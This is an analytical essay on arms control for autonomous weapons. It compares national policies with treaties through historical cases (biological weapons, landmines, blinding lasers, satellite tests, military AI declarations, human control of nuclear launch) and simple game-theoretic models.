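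*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports a series of experiments and concludes that hawks have an advantage at home when they make peace. Participants judged a hawkish or dovish president who withdrew as a gesture toward China. Withdrawing was unpopular in every version, but it raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by only 12. Participants then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, they punished both presidents, the dove more heavily. If China responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove still lost support. Participants were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

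The experiment measured approval of a troop withdrawal, not support for a treaty. Voters may also matter less to a treaty's fate than the experiment suggests. In a Pew poll just before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it.

A hawkish leader may also be less convincing abroad. In similar surveys in 2021, Americans generally found a Russian leader's offer to close Russian bases in the Arctic less sincere if the leader had a hawkish reputation.

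Hawkish presidents can more easily win domestic support for a treaty, but this helps only if they want one. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a sufficiently hawkish president refuses to make even the smallest concession the other country requires, so there is no treaty to ratify. The Trump administration could probably get a treaty on autonomous weapons through the Senate more easily than a Democratic president could, but it opposes binding rules.

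### "Human control" or "human judgment"?

At the UN talks, campaigners and many governments have asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, a phrase that the NGO Article 36 popularised in 2013. American delegates preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In 2018 they argued that a weapon could carry out a commander's intentions without constant human control, and sometimes more accurately than one that a person steered. For example, a missile that guides itself to a target may hit fewer bystanders than an unguided shell.

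If a treaty required "control", other governments could argue that the United States had to change or withdraw weapons its directive allows, such as a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. If the treaty required only "judgment", the Pentagon could probably keep all its programmes, and fewer senators would have reason to object. Drafts of the experts' text in 2024 and 2025 combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Supporters of each word could accept that phrase partly because they could emphasise the half they preferred.

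A policy that exists before the talks gives diplomats a ready-made position, and the department that wrote it will defend it. But a directive gives them less bargaining power than a law would, because foreign negotiators know that the defense secretary can rewrite it. An American delegate cannot credibly say that the government has no choice, but could if Congress made the same words law. Other states might then have to accept the American wording or negotiate without the United States.

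National wording also does not determine how a government votes. The United States supported the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and, under a new president, opposed the next one in 2025. The same edition of the directive was in force for both votes.

The legal form of the text due in 2028 will affect whether it needs Senate approval. A protocol to the CCW normally would, and even an uncontroversial one can wait a long time. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, but the Senate did not approve it until 2008. The delay supports the American argument that states can apply a non-binding text sooner. The approval shows that the Senate will eventually accept a binding limit if the armed forces have little use for the weapon.

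### Parliaments that want a ban

Legislators can also push a government towards a treaty. In July 2018 Belgium's House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to work for an international ban on "killer robots" and to keep them out of the Belgian armed forces. Eight years later, Belgium was one of the seven states that pressed the CCW to negotiate a protocol. The resolution may have contributed to that position, but Belgium had also campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, and it had few autonomous weapons programmes to protect.

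The European Parliament had more leverage because it could refuse to approve a budget law. In September 2018 it voted 566 to 47 to call for a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control. It then used negotiations over the European Defence Fund to secure limits on the fund's spending on such weapons.

Political promises made at home do not always become a government's position in treaty negotiations. In 2018 the parties in Germany's governing coalition agreed to seek a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons beyond human control. At the UN, however, Germany and France were proposing a non-binding political declaration, which they thought more countries would accept. A parliament whose approval is required can stop its government from joining a treaty, but it usually has no comparable way to make the government negotiate one, and it cannot make other countries agree.

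## When has one state's restraint led others to follow?

When a state gives up a weapon on its own, its allies often follow, but its rivals seldom do. Rivals have followed mainly when they also had little use for the weapon or already wanted to get rid of it. The worst failure came after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed, then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. In 2023 and 2024, more than 50 states endorsed an American list of good practices for military AI, but China and Russia did not. The United States has since stopped promoting the list.

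### The case for leading by example

In a 2012 essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that states should govern autonomous weapons through their own standards instead of a treaty. Their *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) argued that a ban would fail. Autonomy increases gradually as sensors and software improve, so negotiators would never agree on when a weapon becomes autonomous, and the states most likely to build such weapons would stay out or cheat. The paper also objected that a ban might rule out weapons that turn out to spare civilians better than frightened soldiers do.

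They proposed instead that the United States develop standards inside its own weapons programmes, which it could then "carry outwards" to other countries. Lawyers and engineers would apply the rules on distinction and proportionality from the research stage, before a design became too expensive to change. The Pentagon would publish its general policy and explain its legal reasoning from time to time. It would show test results to close allies and describe its vetting procedures publicly. Later, the United States might use the same standards to decide which weapons to export.

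Anderson and Waxman wanted diplomacy, including talks among allies and expert groups like the one that wrote the Tallinn Manual on the law of cyber warfare. They thought that binding rules written too early would either go out of date or be too vague to matter.

Publishing a standard might influence other governments in several ways. A rival that knows an army tests its drones carefully and supervises them may feel less pressure to rush its own into service. An ally with few specialists can copy the standard, and allies who fight together need compatible rules. A government that states a rule publicly also gives its critics something to quote if it later drops the rule.

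Diplomats call steps like these transparency and confidence-building measures. They make armed forces more predictable without necessarily limiting them. In 1986, for example, 35 states in Europe and North America agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and let foreign observers watch. For autonomous weapons, states could exchange their review procedures, invite foreign officers to trials, or announce how an uncrewed ship will behave when another vessel comes close. A government may accept such measures more easily than an inspection because it chooses what to show, but for the same reason a suspicious rival learns less from them. Participation can also be poor. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories since 1987, but in many years fewer than half sent one.

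### Why a rival might not believe it

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is honest about restraining its drones. The rival promises that an operator will approve every attack. A dishonest government can make this promise as easily as an honest one, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

Now suppose the rival destroys 5,000 autonomous drones in front of foreign observers. If every honest government would do this but only one cheat in ten would, the estimated chance that the rival is honest should rise to about 91 percent, which is 0.5 divided by 0.5 + 0.05. The figures are invented, but they show why rivals give more weight to actions that few cheats would take than to announcements. An equally convincing action is hard to take with software, because a state can delete a program in front of witnesses and keep a copy.

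Anderson and Waxman conceded that broad principles may persuade few people when the important facts are buried in computer code. They proposed openness about procedures, which would probably reassure an ally more than an enemy. They also pointed out that an autonomous weapon that breaks the law is quicker and cheaper to build than one that obeys it. A less scrupulous rival could therefore welcome American restraint without spending the money to match it.

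### Biological weapons: a treaty that hid a programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, even for retaliation, and limited American research to defence. A few months later he added toxins, poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and turned some of its laboratories over to medical research. It gave up little military strength, because biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction if a superpower kept it.

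Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s and was already proposing a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention turned one president's decision into a legal duty for every party, including many states that had never had such weapons but might have wanted them later.

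The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it and moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They knew that the Americans had ordered the destruction of their stocks and that many scientists had lost their jobs, but they assumed the work had continued in secret. Nixon's gesture involved a sacrifice, as in the drone example, but it failed because Soviet officials could not tell a closed programme from a hidden one, and the treaty, which had no inspectors, did not help them find out.

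### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar cuts. The two countries had needed nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July.

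No other case here shows a rival following so quickly, but the circumstances were exceptional. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of warheads scattered across the republics. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many of the American weapons in Europe could reach only countries that were becoming friendly. Bush gave up weapons he no longer needed, and Gorbachev had strong reasons to bring his own home. The American announcement probably made it easier for him to give the order.

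Both sides withdrew thousands of warheads, but no treaty followed, and neither side accepted inspections or had to publish full figures. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some of the army weapons it had promised to eliminate, and without a treaty the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

### Landmines: a small state with company

In 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by statute. It destroyed more than 400,000 mines but gave up little, because its main manufacturer had already stopped making them and its neighbours were allies.

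Other European countries passed bans over the next two years. In May 1996 the CCW's members, who had to decide by consensus, agreed only on weak new limits for mines. That October, Canada invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Belgium hosted a preparatory conference in June 1997, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December. Belgium's statute showed that a NATO member could legislate a ban, but Canada's deadline and a worldwide campaign by aid and human rights groups probably did more to get states to sign.

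The treaty imposed duties on every state that joined, which a Belgian law could not do. Each party has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, though it can ask for more time for clearance. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have left.

### Blinding lasers: Washington follows, then leads

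American policy on blinding lasers is mixed evidence that internal review works, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Anderson and Waxman list these lasers among the weapons that Pentagon lawyers rejected in the 1990s. But in 1988 an Army legal opinion found that using lasers against soldiers was lawful, and the Army went on to develop a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. The American government also resisted a ban that Sweden, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch campaigned for.

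In September 1995, under pressure from abroad and at home, US Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. This change in US policy helped to bring about a treaty, the protocol against such lasers that CCW members adopted the next month. The US Army also cancelled its laser. China, where a company was offering a portable laser weapon for sale that year, later joined the protocol.

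The Pentagon lost only one small programme, because the protocol did not restrict its other lasers. The protocol also gave other countries a matching legal promise, which Perry's policy could not do, and made it harder for a later secretary to withdraw the American rule.

### Satellite tests: visible, but not copied by rivals

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth against satellites. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its old satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States gave up little by promising this, because it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. The promise covers only tests, so American forces can keep the missiles and use them in a war.

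Canada, Japan, Britain and others made the same promise, and by 2024 nearly 40 states had done so, most of them American allies. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. Those three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite in a test. Russia and China objected that the resolution did not restrict the weapons themselves, and preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space.

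Rivals refused to join the pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests, even though no state could easily break it in secret, because radars around the world would detect the debris. No treaty covers these tests, so Russia, China or India could legally conduct another one.

### The Political Declaration on military AI

Anderson and Waxman's plan got its closest trial in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It contains ten voluntary measures and covers all military AI, including payroll software. Among other things, states should:

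- review the legality of their systems and put senior officials in charge of those with "high-consequence applications"
- test systems throughout their service life and give each one a well-defined use
- train users to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias
- keep safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, two Pentagon advisers, Steene and Jenks (2023), traced several of these measures to American policy. They gave the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight that the declaration calls for. The measure against unintended bias comes from the Pentagon's AI principles and closely resembles one of NATO's.

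The final November version omits the American directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also drops the February version's call for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. None of the remaining measures requires a state to give up a weapon. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but as Steene and Jenks explain, only a state's own defence staff need to be able to audit its systems.

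Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed the Declaration by mid-November 2023. By March 2024, the number had reached 54, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that analysts thought China cared more about taking part in talks than about limiting its military options.

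The endorsers began to organize around the text. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a two-day meeting where 161 participants from 60 countries planned three working groups. Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty on autonomous weapons, agreed to help chair them, so at least one government saw no conflict between this work and a treaty.

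The work stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting the previous one, and warned of "centralized control" over American forces. In June 2026, it stayed away from the UN's first informal talks on the subject, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Russia, which had also voted against the resolution, attended the talks, as did China, which had supported it.

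There is little evidence that any military changed its practice because of the Declaration. Many endorsers were NATO members that already had similar principles. Japan's 2025 guidelines, issued two years after it endorsed the text, may show some influence, but they also implement Japan's own policy. The Trump administration faced few visible consequences for abandoning the initiative, which dozens of allies had joined. This is evidence against the idea that publishing a policy binds a government to it.

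Other governments may continue working on military AI governance without the United States. The A Coruña summit's document encouraged states to share information on how they oversee military AI, but neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* points out that smaller powers hesitate to sign principles that the largest ones might oppose.

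### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches has spread further among rivals. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials then urged China and Russia to make the same promise.

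In September 2024, China declined to support the Seoul summit's document, mainly because of the document's wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's account of the REAIM summits. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the statement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Russia has not joined a comparable pledge.

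China gave up very little here, even though this looks like a rival following an example, because Xi was promising to keep a power he already had good reason to keep. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over launch decisions, and notes that in China only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch.

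The 2024 statement is also narrower than the three Western powers' 2022 promise. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, stresses that it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not AI in the networks that warn of attacks and carry orders. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are adding AI to those networks, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. A president could abide by the 2024 statement and still order a launch because software had mistaken birds for missiles.

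Follow-up has been slow. CNAS (2026) reports that Trump and Xi did not discuss AI in depth when they met in October 2025, and that no further talks had taken place by May 2026. In late 2025, no nuclear-armed state supported Mexico's UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. In September 2026, two members of Congress asked Trump to seek a commitment from Xi that AI would never launch a nuclear weapon by itself (The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026)).

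When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they apparently reached an understanding on military AI that extended beyond nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in AI-driven military decisions (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single tank on its own could violate a rule covering all military decisions but comply with one covering only major actions.

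*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. If a detailed text exists, publishing it would be an obvious next step. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for the two leaders to extend the nuclear promise to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to verify it. Verification would be very hard because the way launch orders travel is among a nuclear power's most important secrets. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on other questions about either technology.

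### What the successes have in common

| Restraint | Could rivals check it? | Did rivals follow? | What did a treaty add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union signed, then cheated | A legal duty for many states, but no inspections |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Only in part | Yes, within days | No treaty |
| Landmines, 1995 | In part | Most major military powers stayed out | Deadlines and mass destruction of stocks |
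| Blinding lasers, 1995 | In part | Yes, through the treaty | Matching promises from Russia and China |
| Satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | No | No treaty |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Hardly at all | No | No treaty |
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2022 | Hardly at all | China in part, Russia no | No treaty |

In all seven cases, the state that moved first gave up something it valued little. Rivals followed when they also valued it little. Verification mattered less than one might expect, since rivals ignored the promise that was easiest to verify and matched some that nobody could fully verify. Verification matters more when a state could gain by cheating, as the Soviet programme showed.

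Like the CNAS study of arms control, Just Security's 2017 article on earlier weapons bans, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Policy-Making Amid Disruptive Technological Change*, finds that restraint depends on clear limits and fear of retaliation. It adds that a weapon's horror must outweigh its usefulness. The article calls Japan's abandonment of firearms from 1607 until the mid-1800s one of the most successful weapons bans ever. It attributes the ban's success to the government's monopoly on power and lack of foreign enemies, neither of which a country at war is likely to have.

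A promise to keep attack drones under human control is much harder for other states to match than a promise never to let software launch a nuclear weapon. The nuclear promise is fairly clear, and leaders give up nothing they want by making it. With drones, jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomy, and rivals cannot see each other's software.

These cases are a selection, and most are well known because other states followed or a treaty came afterwards. Less successful attempts get less attention. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. President Carter cut American arms exports in 1977 and hoped that other sellers would join him, but talks with the Soviet Union collapsed the next year and European companies kept selling. A full count would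 also include programmes that governments dropped quietly, which their rivals may never have noticed.

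## Do national rules last longer than treaties when rivals arm?

A treaty usually takes longer to abandon than a national policy, but a government may abandon either once it believes it needs the weapon. Since 2020 the United States has reversed its landmine policy three times without a vote in Congress. Five countries that border Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, each after six months' notice. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

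### When restraint needs an agreement

Suppose two rival states can each field an autonomous weapon without safeguards. A state that fields it gains A in military advantage, loses F from failures such as attacks on its own troops, and harms its rival by H. The figures in the table are only illustrative and use A = 5 and H = 4.

| Result for one state | F = 7 | F = 3 | F = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
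| It fields the weapon alone (A − F) | −2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| It holds back alone (−H) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Both field the weapon (A − F − H) | −6 | −2 | 0.5 |

Whatever the rival does, fielding the weapon changes a state's result by A − F. If F is 7, the weapon is so unreliable that fielding it lowers the state's result by 2. Each state therefore chooses not to field it, and a national rule is enough.

If F is 3, each state gains 2 by fielding the weapon, so both field it and end up at −2. They would prefer to hold back together and get 0, but a state that holds back alone gets −4. A national rule cannot solve this problem, so they need an agreement. If F is 0.5, the states would rather both have the weapon than both go without it, so neither wants a treaty.

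With these values of A and H, an agreement is useful only while F is between 1 and 5. A rule that rests on a weapon's unreliability therefore weakens as engineers improve the weapon. Amodei, for instance, objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's AI models are too unreliable for them. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, a commentary from around 2021, describes how a sticky note could make an advanced vision system mistake an apple for an iPod. Governments that wait until such faults are gone may no longer want a treaty.

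Better weapons may also do the enemy more harm. If H rose to 6, both states would be at −1 when both had the weapon, even if it were flawless, so they would still want an agreement.

The model includes harm to civilians only if a government chooses to care about it, and it leaves out other countries, the law and the option of fielding the weapon with safeguards. It also assumes that both governments know F, although developers may be too optimistic about their own product. The two states also choose only once, while real rivals can watch and respond to each other for years.

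### Three reversals of American landmine policy

In 1998 President Clinton set a goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives to mines. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 but promised to give up "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous until something sets them off. US policy on mines changed more sharply in later years.

| Date | President | Change |
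|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | Bars production and purchase of anti-personnel mines, and their use outside Korea |
| January 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere in the world |
| June 2022 | Biden | Restores Obama's limits |
| November 2024 | Biden | Approves mines for Ukraine despite his own ban on transfers |
| December 2025 | Trump | Removes the geographic limits again |

Outsiders had some influence on these decisions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that 21 members of Congress wrote to Biden in June 2021, a year before he restored the limits. But no president had to persuade Congress or explain the change in advance. In December 2025 the public learned of the reversal only after the *Washington Post* saw Hegseth's memo, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The newspaper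 published its report 17 days after he signed the memo.

Hegseth's interim rules took effect the day he signed them. Regional commanders can now authorise mines themselves "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need only notify the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The rules remain in force until he signs a permanent policy.

Biden's landmine exception for Ukraine shows that a president can loosen a rule without repealing it. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russian troops now led their attacks on foot instead of in armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy*, 2024).

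A purely national promise and a treaty on mines have both survived every policy change, probably because the armed forces prefer self-destructing mines anyway. The Department of War memo keeps the promise not to use persistent mines and requires all activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also keeps the United States within the Amended Mines Protocol, a CCW treaty that restricts mines without banning them. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* objects that American stocks date from 1997 or earlier, and that nobody can predict how many would fail to destroy themselves.

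For a long time, American use of landmines changed less than American policy on them. When Obama announced his limits, the government disclosed that it had used a single anti-personnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Just Security. In March 2026, photographs appeared to show American anti-tank mines in a residential area near Shiraz, Iran. This would be the first American use of landmines in more than two decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

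The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, and neither did Biden's limits, so the Shiraz mines are not evidence that the new policy changed what American forces did. But the Gator system that drops these mines can also scatter anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether American forces had used it to scatter anti-personnel mines, and what the current policy was. Hegseth's 90-day deadline for a new policy had passed a month before.

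### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five parliaments supported withdrawal, and the governments filed formal notices between June and August.

Article 20 of the treaty requires a departing state to notify every other party, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and to give a "full explanation" of its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

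Poland argued in its notice that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (Permanent Mission of Poland to the United Nations, *Note verbale dated 20 August 2025 from the Permanent Mission of Poland*, 2025). This is the −4 in the example, the loss from holding back alone. Lithuania added that membership offers no protection, since Russia had used mines widely in Ukraine, which belonged to the treaty. It also promised to fence, mark and record any minefields and to stay in the Amended Mines Protocol (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025).

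The other parties could do little about the withdrawals. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak, according to the Arms Control Association. Responsible Statecraft argues that Lithuania's allies encouraged the withdrawals by hardly protesting when it decided in 2024 to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, which showed other governments that leaving would have few consequences. The argument is plausible, but the five withdrawing countries all had the same reason to fear Russia, so they might have left anyway.

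Finland took months to leave the mine ban treaty, but it will need years to rearm. It had destroyed its mines after joining in 2012. It now plans to buy about a million and to start producing them at home in 2028, with the last deliveries in the 2030s (程, 2026, *芬蘭擬佈百萬枚反人員地雷! 2030年代前恢復禁雷公約前庫存*). The government does not intend to lay them in peacetime. A treaty that makes states destroy weapons can thus slow their rearmament even after they leave. A limit on autonomous weapons would lose much of this effect if armies could restore a banned function with a software update.

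Ukraine could not withdraw in time because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty instead. It invoked a general rule of treaty law that lets a state suspend its obligations after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) explains that Ukraine cited the security assurances it had received in 1994 and said it had relied on them when it joined the treaty. The organisation replied in *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that this rule does not cover armed conflict and that states wrote the mine treaty precisely for wartime.

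The other parties also rejected Ukraine's suspension, but Landmine Monitor researchers found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026). The rule against leaving in wartime kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from using mines. The rule may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave while they were still at peace.

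Even so, the treaty has not collapsed. Three countries joined while the five were leaving, and 162 are still bound by it.

### How New START ended

New START took effect in February 2011 with a ten-year term. The United States and Russia could extend it only once, by up to five years, and in 2021 they extended it for the full five. It therefore expired on 5 February 2026 without either government having to give notice, offer reasons or hold a vote.

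Much of New START had stopped working earlier. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 (Péczeli 2024, *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*). Withdrawal would have required three months' notice, but President Putin announced the suspension in a speech and signed a law on it a week later. New START, like the mine treaty, had no provision for suspension. Russia still promised to respect the limit on warheads, but American inspectors could no longer check.

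| Exit | Formal notice | Took effect | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US landmine policy | None | 2 December 2025, the day Hegseth signed | Decisions by the president and the secretary |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, mine treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Approval at home, notice to all parties and written reasons |
| Finland, mine treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The same |
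| Poland, mine treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The same |
| New START | None | 5 February 2026 | Nothing, because the treaty had a fixed end date |

Unlike Hegseth's memo, the months of notice gave parliaments and allies time to object and rivals time to prepare, though none of the five governments changed its mind.

### What the war in Ukraine does to limits on autonomy

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones, which often lose contact with their operators in the last few hundred metres of their flight. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that software that can finish the attack without a radio link raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An operator still chooses the target in most of these systems, so they would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

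In 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called fully autonomous drones, which choose their own targets, "a logical and inevitable next step." Russia has reportedly used such drones. Neither government had to repeal a public rule for this to happen, because neither had published one that clearly forbade it.

The two-state example shows how jamming can have this effect. Suppose jamming raises the military advantage A from 5 to 8, because the alternative is a drone that doesn't work. A weapon with F = 7 used to leave its owner 2 worse off and now leaves it 1 better off. Both states field it and end up at −3, though the weapon is no more reliable than before.

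War can also make software failures seem less serious. Few civilians remain in the strip along the front where most drones fly, and an army that loses a cheap drone to a decoy loses little. But soldiers who get used to the software there may later use it near a town, where its mistakes would kill civilians. An army under attack also has less to gain from waiting for its enemy to show restraint.

Carns's comments about British weapons suggest that countries at peace are changing their plans too. In July, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) described an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines.

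### Rules that one state can revoke, treaties that some never join

Campaigners for a treaty argue that governments can revoke a national policy whenever they like. American landmine policy and Trump's decision to rescind Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI both support this argument. Human Rights Watch points out in its review of the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 that the Pentagon must update or cancel each of its directives within ten years. The group wants both a treaty and a national law that covers the whole government.

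A government can also weaken a policy by rewriting a definition. The 2012 edition of the directive was meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which included any use of force that damaged people or objects the operators had not intended to target. The 2023 definition covers only force used *against* such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that this leaves out harm to bystanders from a strike on the intended target, though a Pentagon official told the organisation that the change was meant to broaden the term. A similar change to a treaty would normally need the other parties' consent.

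Defenders of national rules reply that treaties bind only the states that choose to join them. The largest military powers never joined the mine treaty, and two of them, the United States and Russia, also resist agreed rules on autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Even states that join may leave when they feel threatened. Of the six NATO members that border Russia, only Norway has stayed in the mine treaty.

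The campaigners are right that a treaty is harder to abandon. Péczeli agrees that states can easily reverse or ignore informal commitments, and adds that binding agreements make it easier to share sensitive information and settle disputes. But the mine treaty has lasted mainly among countries that do not expect an invasion, many of which would not lay mines anyway. A similar treaty would therefore hold less well among states that want autonomous drones than the mine treaty's 162 remaining members suggest.

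The weakness of treaties does not make national rules stronger either. Fear of Russia drove five countries out of the treaty, and it would have put the same pressure on a purely national ban. If that ban had been made by directive, a government could have dropped it in a day. A national rule may last longer where the armed forces prefer it, as with self-destructing mines, or where a legislature has to vote to change it.

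### Limits that last while a rival reciprocates

A state can also write a rule that holds only as long as its rivals show similar restraint. In 1992 Congress passed a law that banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. This condition made the law easier for sceptical legislators to accept. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban and allowed the president to resume testing but did not require it, and the United States did not resume.

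Treaties can include such conditions too. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but agreed to allow 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The treaty survived for a while, but with a much weaker limit.

In September 2025, Putin offered to respect New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty ended, and Trump then called for a new treaty. An offer like this needs no ratification, but without inspections each side has to rely on its own satellites and spies to see whether the other is keeping to the limits.

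A legislature could forbid drones from choosing human targets unless the president certified publicly that a named rival had fielded drones that do so. The law could require evidence, a waiting period and a vote to lift the ban permanently. The law could also require the Pentagon to give notice before it loosens its rules, instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Péczeli describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former American nuclear official, under which the United States and Russia would exchange ten-year plans for missile defences and promise not to change them without, for example, three years' notice.

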